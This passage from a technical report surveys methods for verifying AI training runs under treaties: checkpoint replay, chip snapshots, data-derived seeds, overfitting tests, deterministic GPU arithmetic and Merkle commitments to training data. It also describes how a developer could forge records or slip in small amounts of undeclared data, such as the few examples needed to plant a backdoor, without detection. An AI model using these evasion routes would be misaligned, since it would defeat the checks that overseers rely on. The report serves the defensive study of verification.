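The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the developer claims they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer with the distribution it should have been drawn from. In the experiments, a small network's weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps and a larger network's after one, when both networks were still doing little better than guessing. A developer that started from an existing model must also supply a record for that model, and for any earlier models it was built from, back to a random start.

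Next come the replays. For each *epoch*, or pass through the training data, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and replays the Q intervals with the largest movements. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training usually proceeds in small moves, while a forger who cuts corners is likely to leave large jumps. An interval passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W is the saved checkpoint at the end of the interval, W′ is the result of replaying from the checkpoint at its start, d measures the distance between them, and δ is the tolerance.

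The tolerance must be larger than any difference that honest replays produce, but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. To measure the gap between these limits, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each on 50,000 small pictures for 200 epochs of 390 steps. The table shows how far replays of ResNet-20 ended from the saved weights, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models.

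| Length of the replay | Distance from the saved weights |
|---|---|
| One step (largest error found) | 0.1% |
| The whole run | 95.5% |
| The whole run, using software options that reduce randomness | 56.9% |

A complete rerun with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. An honest developer would therefore have failed Berghoff's full rerun. The software options reduced the error for the smaller network only, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Short intervals are therefore necessary, and they also take little compute to replay. Each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, so the differences have less time to build up.

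For E epochs of S steps each, a developer who saves a checkpoint every k steps stores ES/k checkpoints, and a verifier who replays Q intervals per epoch repeats a share Qk/S of the run. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, kept the replay error well below the distance between independent models, and they concluded that the method needs no extra storage. But each epoch is then a single interval, so replaying one interval per epoch means repeating the entire run. For the verifier to replay only 10%, the developer would have to save the weights every 39 steps, which makes 2,000 checkpoints instead of 200.

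The number of epochs also affects how much data the developer has to reveal. The developer can keep its dataset private except for the batches that the verifier wants to replay. The expected share revealed is 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E. If the verifier replays 10% of each epoch, the developer reveals practically all of the data over 200 epochs, but only 10% for a language model trained on its data once.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computing as honest training, because even checking a guess at the previous weights takes as much computing as a training step. In 2022, however, other researchers produced false records that passed verification. Replay tests whether each checkpoint follows from the one before, and a forger can pass that test without having done the training the record describes.

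The rule for choosing intervals was also a weakness, because a forger can calculate which intervals have the largest movements. Berghoff had already warned against a predictable choice. Later protocols such as OVIG kept replay but selected the intervals only after the commitment.

### Snapshots that the developer must explain

A developer under a treaty is a more dangerous opponent than a thief because it has the true record to work from and might spend more on forging a false one than it spent on the training. Shavit addressed this in 2023 by requiring the record to match evidence that the developer had not written.

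A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights, typically millions or billions of numbers, and updates it at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments, copies this portion to the developer's storage and computes a hash of it. The firmware then stores the hash in memory that only it can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew it could load false weights just before each pause.

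When an inspector finds such a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the copied weights and a training transcript that leads to them. The copy has to match the hash exactly, which is easy if the developer saved the file at the time. A replay of the transcript only has to come close to the copy, so numerical differences between runs are acceptable. Shavit also requires transcripts for small runs, because an inspector can't tell how large a run was from one portion of its weights.

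In the earlier designs, the verifier could not detect a run that the developer left out of its records. Here the developer has to account for every snapshot on an inspected chip, including those from undeclared runs.

It could still account for a snapshot with a false transcript. Shavit calls the missing safeguard a *proof of training transcript* and defines its strength by two quantities. The verifier's check must take at most J units of computing time, and no method of building a substantially different transcript that passes may take less than F. He had no protocol with a provably high F, but suggested several ways to make forgery harder:

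- Developers could have to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a public program. This would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last had ended.
- The chip could log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the developer does not yet know which weights a false record would have to reach.
- Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, since the developer has to commit to its transcript before it sees them.

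### How many chips to inspect

The inspector needs to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run. Let the run take H operations over T days. If each chip performs a operations a day, the run needs at least H/(aT) of the developer's C chips. If each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it took at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). A randomly chosen chip therefore yields evidence with probability

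q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)),

and to succeed with probability p, inspectors must examine about

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips over the course of the run. Shavit sets p at 90%, f at 0.1, T at a year and T_m at 30 days, for chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. The table shows the results for two past models and for three projected ones that follow the training recipe of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind.

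| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights (projected) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion weights (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

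How easily a training run can be found depends on the share of the chips it occupies. PaLM would need only 82 H100 chips for a year, whereas the trillion-weight model would need about 4,000. As chips get faster and more numerous, a run of a given size occupies a smaller share and becomes harder to find.

Shavit also imagines a single agency monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch a training run of 10^25 operations, the agency would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, it would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

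These figures are cautious because they assume that chips always work at full speed. A run at 40% of full speed would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, so inspectors could find PaLM with about 1,200 inspections instead of 3,000. But Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation. A developer who used fewer chips for up to 100 times as long would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%, and using more chips for a shorter time would never lower it.

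The calculation requires a correct value of C, so Shavit proposes an international registry of who owns each chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips suitable for efficient training. Monitors could count the chips these factories made and track them to their owners, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Inspectors would then ask for chips by serial number, which addresses the problem of chips missing from the developer's own list and also tests whether the owner still has them.

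Inspectors would also look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but he expects the attack to leave visible damage. He acknowledges that many of the AI chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. He also acknowledges that the firmware cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor. Later proposals also require a record to match outside evidence, but some would collect that evidence off the chip, with power meters and network taps.

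### Letting the data choose the seed

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the problem of false transcripts. They define a *proof of training data* as a protocol that convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a given set of weights. The verifier should nearly always accept an honest record and nearly always reject one that names a different dataset, whatever feasible amount of computing power the forger uses. This definition drops the limit that proof-of-learning had assumed on the forger's computing power. Choi and colleagues offer their protocol as a set of practical tests and do not prove that it meets the definition.

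A forger who already has the finished weights can try to choose initial weights or training data that appear to lead there. In the simplest case, the record claims that the "random" initial weights were the final ones and that no training took place. Choi and colleagues take this freedom away by deriving the random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d1) || H(d2) || … || H(dn) || r)

Here d1 to dn are the documents and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. A public program turns s into the initial weights and the order of the documents. It also sets aside the last documents in that order as a held-out set, on which the model never trains.

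Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it every initial weight and the order of the training data. A forger cannot tailor the documents to the initial weights, because those weights are unknown until the documents are final. In effect, the run contains a commitment to its dataset from the first step. The verifier needs only the hashes of the documents to recompute the seed. Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, so that the developer can reveal some documents without the rest. Deriving the seed from the documents works on any chip, unlike Shavit's advance logging, but it does not date the run, so the developer still has to publish a commitment at the time.

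The number r lets a developer train several models on the same data, but it also gives a forger about 4.3 billion seeds to try. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is too few for a forgery to succeed, because large networks with different initial weights can reach an enormous number of different final weights, and the chance of reaching a particular set is tiny. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which conditions a neural network must meet for the argument to hold.

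### Using a model's brief overfitting

The verifier still has to check that the developer used these documents in this order. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign of this than replay. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. This is a form of *overfitting*, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure it as

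M(d, W) = average error on the held-out documents − error on d.

The change over interval i, which runs from checkpoint W_(i−1) to W_i, is

ΔM = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1)).

If the model trained on d during that interval, ΔM is usually higher than for other documents.

To test the order, the verifier takes a random sample of the documents that the developer assigned to an interval and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for all the training data. If the order is false, each document is as likely to fall above the median as below it. The probability of 65 or more out of 100 falling above it by chance is about 0.2%, so a result of 65 means the interval probably did contain the documents. If the verifier pools the results from many intervals, it needs only a few documents from each.

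A similar comparison limits how many documents the developer can have skipped. Suppose 10% of the held-out documents fall below some value of ΔM. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 4% of all the claimed documents do, the developer can have skipped at most 4/10, or 40%, of the claimed documents. A high limit does not prove that the developer skipped anything, but it gives the verifier a reason to replay the interval.

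Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and on Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights themselves, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) over 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. For Pythia, they used published checkpoints of models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights, because EleutherAI had also released the exact order of the training data.

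On average, the advantage was greatest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the documents. A 1% sample of the data was enough to show this, and sometimes 0.1% was enough. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker toward the end of training. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect was hard to see in the last 18 checkpoints, and the limit on skipped documents was too loose to be useful. In the largest, the effect remained clear to the end. This is encouraging for today's far larger models, although the experiments included no model above a billion weights.

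They also forged records of the GPT-2 run. In one forgery, they joined one run's early checkpoints to another's later checkpoints. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting advantage on the documents from before it. When they hid the jump behind artificial checkpoints, the ordinary error curve looked normal, but those checkpoints showed no advantage on the documents supposedly just used in training. In other tests, they skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of an interval's documents, and the limit on skipped data distinguished even the 5% case from honest training.

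The new tests require as little as 1.3% of the computing power of the original run. For each interval, the verifier measures errors on four samples, each equal to 1% of the interval's data: the claimed documents at the beginning and at the end, other training documents, and held-out documents. Measuring the error on a document takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%.

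This figure leaves out replays, which the protocol still needs for suspicious intervals and a few random ones. The GPT-2 run has 18 intervals, so each replay adds 5.6%, and a verifier that replayed two would use more than 12% in all. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the compute needed for each replay, but the developer would have to store the extra checkpoints.

### Small amounts of undeclared data

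The overfitting test works only on documents that the verifier knows about. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one interval of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from a different source (computer code). The test did not detect the additions. However, the weights moved farther than in neighboring intervals, and a replay without the extra data produced weights measurably different from those in the saved checkpoint. With the smallest Pythia model, a replay revealed an addition of about 3%.

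If the developer adds data to every interval, no interval stands out, which is one reason the verifier replays some at random. If the developer leaves out declared documents to keep the movement of the weights normal, the test for skipped data can catch it. But a modest addition to a few intervals can escape all these checks. For example, a million tokens of forbidden text, roughly ten books, would make up 0.2% of one interval in the GPT-2 run and about 0.01% of the whole run. A verifier that replayed one random interval would have a one-in-18 chance of choosing the one with the added text, and even then the effect could be too small to distinguish from numerical differences.

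Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or the few examples needed to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. How serious this is depends on the rule being enforced. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a public trust license training data to companies for a share of their revenue, and verify that those who claim to use its data use nothing else. Such a trust could probably tolerate a few undetected books, but a ban on training with instructions for building a weapon would fail if even a few such documents went undetected.

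The developer must also compute the seed before training, so the data must already exist. If the data arrive in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch. This does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task and so produces much of its training data during training. Shavit's advance logging has the same limitation, which has become more important as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning.

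Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the data, weights and code and will keep them secret. Rival states would need something like Shavit's trusted cluster, with hardware able to reproduce the developer's run. To reduce the hardware needed, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer replay a chosen interval itself and save checkpoints more often. The verifier could then pick a shorter interval between these checkpoints, and the process could repeat until the interval is short enough for the verifier to replay. Liu and Sharma's 2026 system checks individual weight updates, the smallest possible unit.

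## Making a run repeatable enough to check, 2024 to 2026

The simplest check would be for the verifier to rerun a stretch of training, hash the resulting weights and compare that hash with the one the developer committed to. With ordinary hardware and software, however, an honest developer can fail this test, because a difference of one bit in one weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody can tell from the two hashes whether the weights were almost identical or came from unrelated runs.

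### Why the same sum gives different answers

Computers store a neural network's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after nearly every operation. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with 16-bit numbers, the largest of which is 65,504. Near that limit, neighboring numbers are 32 apart. The sum of 65,504, −65,504 and 1 then depends on where the computer starts:

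(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The bracket in the second line should equal −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Both answers are valid under the rules of floating-point arithmetic. The differences in training are usually much smaller, but they can accumulate because each step builds on the results of the one before.

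A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. Several things affect the order:

- In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change from run to run on the same chip.
- Chips with different numbers of processors split the work differently.
- Software libraries choose how to split a sum according to the size of the matrices.
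- The circuits themselves differ. Badash and colleagues found that Nvidia's A100 generation adds eight products to the running total and then another eight, while the H100 generation adds all 16 at once.

Software settings can remove the first cause. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used them in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* and got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU. Runs on three different types of GPU still produced three different image classifiers, with accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

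Even the random numbers used in training can differ between GPUs given the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues tested five types of GPU and found that PyTorch, a widely used training library, produced the same numbers on all of them only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers at a time. At 40,961, one of the older GPUs diverged from the rest. They solved this by splitting large requests into smaller ones, but a developer that recorded only its seeds would not have recorded enough to guarantee the same numbers on another type of GPU.

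### Accepting a near miss or requiring an exact match

Proof-of-learning, the 2021 protocol, accepts a replay that ends within a set distance of the saved weights. The developer can train as usual, and the verifier can use a different chip. But the verifier needs the full checkpoint at the end of the interval, because it cannot calculate that distance from a hash. A dishonest developer can also make any change small enough to stay within the tolerance. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against someone who deliberately exploits them.

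Requiring an exact match removes this freedom, and a 32-byte hash is enough to check the result. But the developer must control the order of every sum that affects the weights, which slows training. It also ties the record to particular hardware and software, unless the developer uses one of the methods that make different chips produce identical results.

### Logging the direction of rounding

Srivastava and colleagues developed one such method, an "optimistic" protocol in which everyone accepts the developer's result unless someone challenges it. The challenger then repeats the entire run, possibly on another type of GPU, and should get exactly the same weights.

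The developer and the verifier both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences caused by the order of addition first appear in the last few bits, so rounding normally erases them. Rounding fails to do this when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if values were rounded to whole numbers, a result of 5.501 on the developer's chip would become 6, while 5.499 on the verifier's would become 5.

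The developer therefore keeps a *rounding log*. It records "up" when the developer rounds this value up to 6, so a verifier that gets 5.499 also rounds up to 6. But copying every direction would cause new errors. If the developer gets 5.001 and rounds down to 5, a verifier that gets 4.999 and also rounds down gets 4. So the developer logs "ignore" for any value close to a whole number, and the verifier rounds that value to the nearest whole number.

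The method produced exact matches between every pair of three GPU types, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million. Srivastava and colleagues found that a GPT-2 step took the developer 11 seconds and the verifier 13.5, compared with 8 seconds without rounding or logging. For the image classifier, the times were 28 and 31 seconds, compared with 24.

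Storage is the larger problem. The compressed log takes up about 20 MB per step for GPT-2, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the model's state at every step, but each of those steps covered only 512 tokens. At the same rate, a run on 10 trillion tokens would produce about 390 petabytes of logs, and a larger model would log more per token. Nearly all of it would go unused. The verifier needed only about 21 of the roughly 92 million entries for one GPT-2 step to correct its rounding, but the developer cannot predict which ones.

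A dishonest developer that knows which GPU the verifier will use can also find the values where the verifier will follow the log, and pick whichever direction it prefers for each. At 21 values a step, a run of 2,000 steps offers about 42,000 such choices. But the resulting models are all very similar. Models that differed only because of the GPU were about 1.1 units apart in their weights, while changing the order of the training data moved them 133 units apart. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a developer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they leave open what it could achieve.

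### Finding the first disputed step

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree can find where their runs first differed. In Srivastava and colleagues' protocol, each side hashes its weights at regular intervals and puts the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, the parties compare the left halves of their trees. They continue in the left half if it differs and in the right half otherwise, halving the range each time until they reach two neighboring checkpoints where the first matches and the second doesn't. For a million checkpoints, this takes 20 rounds. A judge then needs to rerun only the steps between those two checkpoints.

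*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduced the judge's work further. It is designed for a client who gives the same job to several companies and wants the right answer even if only one of them is honest. In a run of 100,000 steps, for example, two companies first exchange hashes of their training states from every 1,000th step. They rerun the first interval where they disagree, hashing every tenth step, and then rerun the disputed ten steps, hashing each one. This identifies the first disputed step after each company has repeated about 1% of its run.

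In the second phase, the judge examines that step, which is a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. Each company hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the judge finds the first operation where the two lists differ. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the judge consults the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the judge traces it back to an earlier output or to the starting checkpoint, which both sides agreed on. The judge has to calculate something only if they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and then only for that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

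Verde uses a library called RepOps to make different chips produce the same results without a rounding log. RepOps fixes the order in which a chip adds up the terms of each entry in a matrix product. The chip can still compute many entries at once, because each is a separate sum. With RepOps, training a model with about a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older, smaller GPU. The tests covered only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per run, whereas developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, mostly in lower precision.

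In both protocols, a second party has to repeat the whole run. A rival state is unlikely to do this for a frontier model, since it would need the developer's data and code and as much computing power as the developer used. If a sampled replay fails, it could still use the same search to narrow the dispute from an interval to a single operation. The search works only if the developer can reproduce its own committed result.

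### What determinism costs on one type of chip

Making runs repeatable on a single type of chip adds much less overhead than making different types of chip produce the same results. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured the overhead in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, as part of a larger design for proving facts about a training run. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, with the weights divided among the chips.

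| Length of each training text, in tokens | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time comes from the backward pass of *attention*, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. The backward pass works out how to change the weights. Many processors add to the same sums during this pass, and in deterministic mode they must do so in a fixed order, which leaves some of them waiting. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, found that this lowers the speed of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%. They reduced the waiting by starting each processor on a different block, so that fewer add to the same sum at once, and this made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. Even if both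 maximum figures applied to the same case, it would still be about 20% slower than the ordinary version.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply their overhead range of 1.6 to 8.2% to a model with 405 billion weights, for which it would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to a $100 million run. This extrapolates from eight chips to many thousands. The percentage also rises with text length, and they measured nothing longer than 8,192 tokens.

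*Tensor parallelism* is harder to make repeatable, because several chips share the work of a single layer and must add up their partial results at every layer. On eight linked H100s, Nvidia's fast method for these additions stopped being deterministic above 128 MB. The two deterministic alternatives lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better one could make each step 6 to 10% longer, but they expect the chips to hide much of the delay by calculating while they wait. They have not tested this on a complete run. They propose a purpose-built program that always adds the eight results in the same order.

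At least one leading developer already trains deterministically. *DeepSeek-V4*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its 2026 models, describes an end-to-end deterministic system that helps its engineers find faults and understand sudden jumps in the training error (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek gives each processor its own buffer and adds the buffers in a fixed order, whereas processors used to add to a shared total as they finished. It also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own. DeepSeek's experience shows that determinism is practical at this scale. The company describes the overhead as minimal but gives no percentage.

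The American company Thinking Machines worked on a related problem. A model's answer to one user can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, because that number changes how the software splits its sums. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's method produced 1,000 identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the first version was roughly 60% slower. If generation is repeatable, a verifier checking records of reinforcement learning can use the weights and seeds to recreate the text that the model learned from. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects, including Thinking Machines', that make the generating and training software agree to the last bit.

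### Whether one component can spoil the match

A training system combines parts from many suppliers. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that if just one part adds numbers in a different order, the whole system's results no longer match. Some of the parts are outside the developer's control. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, so users cannot see exactly how it orders its sums. The chip's driver sometimes translates a program into machine code only when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program.

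One reply is that the developer does not have to preserve the whole system if it records everything that determines the order of operations. For matrix multiplication, Yang and colleagues reduce this to a short description of where the software cuts each sum into parts, how many products the chip combines before it rounds, how precisely it stores the partial sums and how it merges them. They leave out settings that affect only speed. Two machines that follow the same description should produce the same bits.

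Yang and colleagues worked out these descriptions for cuBLAS without seeing its code. They filled a long sum with zeros, except for a large number, its negative and a tiny number. If the large number is added to the same running total as the tiny one, rounding wipes out the tiny one and the answer is zero. The tiny number survives if the large number and its negative cancel in a separate part of the sum. By moving the pair along the sum, they could find where cuBLAS divided it. In one case, cuBLAS had divided a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192. The researchers then wrote their own version and compared it with cuBLAS on 110,813 random matrix shapes. The results matched on all but 60, where cuBLAS has a bug that drops the end of very long sums.

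So the reply holds for matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in training. For attention, Yang and colleagues offer only a theoretical description. The reply also fails wherever processors add their results in the order they arrive, because the developer would have to log the order of every such addition. Avoiding those additions, as DeepSeek did, is far more practical.

Hardware faults are harder to handle, because chips occasionally miscalculate without warning and no description of the intended order can reproduce a random error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which means 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. If the verifier divides the run into 1,000 intervals for replay and every error changes a weight, between 10% and 63% of the intervals would fail an exact match. With 100,000 intervals, the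 share would fall to 1% or less. An error in one interval does not make later ones fail, because each replay starts from a saved checkpoint that already includes the effects of earlier errors.

Searching for the disputed operation would not clear the developer, because the developer could not reproduce its own faulty result either. The verifier could excuse a few small mismatches, but a dishonest developer might then disguise deliberate changes as faults. Distinguishing faults from deliberate changes is still an open problem. The best protection is for the developer to repeat steps during the run, while it can still correct or document an error.

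### Replaying a 2026 run in 2036

By 2036, the developer will probably have scrapped its chips and replaced its software several times. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how much has to stay the same even when a model is only generating text. Its experiments gave identical results when the researchers fixed the GPU model, the versions of the main software, the number format and how they split the AI model across chips. Training adds the backward pass, the optimizer and far more communication between chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a specification that records much of this. The following list draws on that specification and on the problems that Yang and Srivastava and their colleagues found.

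| What to record | Why a later replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The compiled programs, and the versions of the compiler, libraries and driver | The same source code can compile into a different order of operations |
| The method used for each matrix multiplication and attention operation | It determines how the chip splits and merges sums |
| Number formats, the precision of running totals and rounding rules | They determine what each addition loses |
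| Which chips held which parts of the model and data | This determines which partial sums exist |
| The order in which chips combined their results | A different order can change the total |
| The random number generator as well as the seeds | One seed can give different numbers on different chips |
| The exact model of chip | The circuits of different generations can add in different ways |

These records are small compared with the checkpoints, but the developer has to commit to them during the run. Otherwise it could try many orders of operations afterwards and pick the one with the most convenient result.

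The verifier could use fewer chips than the original run by working through each chip's share in turn, as long as it combined the results in the recorded order. But it would need to imitate the old circuits. Badash and colleagues have shown that this is possible for matrix multiplication. They fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia GPUs to find out in what order each one adds, how many digits it keeps and when it rounds. They then wrote programs for an ordinary processor that matched the real chips bit for bit in tests on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices.

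An imitation of this kind is slow, but the verifier needs it only for the intervals being replayed. If it ran 1,000 times slower than the original chips, replaying 0.01% of a run would take a tenth of the original computing time on equally fast hardware. For a developer that expects only a few replays, this seems to add less computing time than slowing the whole run by 67% so that different chips produce the same results from the start. But nobody has yet imitated a complete training step this way. Badash and colleagues have not covered attention, chips from other manufacturers or training across many machines.

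The tests also require working chips, so both sides should test the hardware and agree on the imitation while the 2026 chips are still running, then include the imitation in the commitment. Otherwise, a developer whose replay fails in 2036 can blame the imitation, and there may be no original chip left to test that claim.

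## Committing to training data, from whole corpora to single documents

Replaying a training run tests whether the recorded data produce the recorded weights. Many disputes about a past run concern only the data, such as whether the developer trained on a certain novel, the answers to a public exam or a manual for making nerve agents. A developer with a suitable Merkle tree can answer such questions without rerunning anything. The amount of data it put into each leaf determines which questions it can answer, and it cannot change that amount after publishing the root.

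### What one leaf can hold

| One leaf holds | What the developer can show later | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A file, such as a gigabyte of web pages | That it held one exact release of a public dataset | Whether a particular page is in the file, unless it opens the whole file |
| A document | That an exact document was or was not in the collection | When or how often the model trained on it, or whether another document quotes it |
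| A training batch | What the model saw at a given step | Whether a document appeared anywhere in the run, unless it opens every batch |
| A run of about 50 characters or tokens | That a passage occurs somewhere, even inside a longer text | Which document the passage came from |

Smaller leaves mean more hashes, which take up more storage. Ten trillion tokens of text, about 40 terabytes, might fill 40,000 files and contain ten billion documents. Storing a 32-byte hash for every overlapping run of tokens would take 320 terabytes, eight times as much as the text.

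A developer can commit to both files and documents by building a small tree over the documents in each file and using its root as the file's leaf. Batches need a separate tree because developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so one piece may contain the end of one document and the start of another.

### Proving that a document was or was not in the set

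For disputes about what a model learned from, the document is usually the right unit to commit to. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree that lets a developer prove whether any given document was in its training set while revealing nothing about the others. The tree gives every document an address that looks random and that only the developer can compute. In a sorted tree, proving that a document is absent reveals the two documents on either side of where it would be.

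The address comes from a *verifiable random function*, a kind of hash that takes a secret key to compute but only a public key to check. The developer draws a secret key k and publishes the matching public key. For a document D it calculates

y = G(D)^k and a = H(y)

where G converts the document into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out k from the public key. The bits of a describe a path down the tree, as map coordinates do in the North Korean proposal, and at the end of the path the developer stores a salted hash of D. It can also produce a short proof that y is correct for D, and no other value of y would pass the check. To show that D is in the set, it sends y, the proof for y and the hashes along the path.

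An address has far more bits than the tree needs, so the tree skips empty branches. Each inner node records the first bits shared by all addresses below it. Suppose the address of D begins 01100, and the tree has a node for 011 whose two branches lead to addresses beginning 01101 and 0111. D's address matches neither, so D is not in the tree. The developer can prove this by revealing that node and the path to it, without disclosing any document.

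Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process using code from Parakeet, a registry system designed for use in WhatsApp. Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. Larger trees did not fit in memory, but the researchers expect a version that uses disk storage to handle billions of entries. At the measured speed, a tree of ten billion documents would take under three hours to build, plus time for disk access. Reading and hashing the data takes longer. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing a one-terabyte file in separate one-gigabyte pieces took 800 seconds, so 40 terabytes would take about nine hours. Both steps are short compared with a training run of several months.

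Like any commitment, the tree does not show that the record is true. The developer may have trained on other documents. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could check the training, the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof of it, or special hardware could compute the root during training and attest to the result. They leave all three to future work.

### What the developer collected and what the model saw

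A commitment to a corpus fixes what the developer collected, while a commitment to the batches fixes the data it says it fed to the model, and in what order. The collected data and the training data can differ greatly even when the developer is honest. The Pile, a public collection of text, contains 825 GiB of documents, but the version its makers distribute for training is 1,254 GiB because they gave some parts extra weight. Filters also remove documents before training. If a developer commits only to its corpus, it can prove that a book was in the collection, but the model may never have been trained on it.

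*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to connect the two. Each leaf is a hash of a training example together with its source, license and a digest of its processing. A public seed and the step number determine which leaves go into each batch, and the developer supplies an inclusion proof for each leaf. The developer can also prove that the number of examples selected from each category of data stayed below an agreed limit. A treaty could use this to cap the share of military documents, for example, but somebody would have to check that the developer had labeled them correctly.

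*OVIG* likewise fixes the dataset and the rules for making batches before training starts, so that both sides can work out the schedule independently. A developer that changes its data mixture partway through a run would have to commit to a new schedule at that point.

A verifier could use similar sampling to check the filtering stage, which Balan and colleagues found to be the weak point of existing pipelines. The developer would commit to the raw corpus, the filter program and the final set. The verifier would then run the filter on randomly chosen raw documents and compare the results with the final set. It would also pick documents from the final set and ask for their raw originals, which would expose large additions. Removing duplicates is harder to check, because the decision to drop one document depends on all the others.

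### The same text in different bytes

An absence proof covers one exact string of bytes. Any change to those bytes gives a new hash, even an extra space or a difference that no reader can see. For example, a computer can store é as one two-byte character or as an e followed by an accent, which takes three bytes in total.

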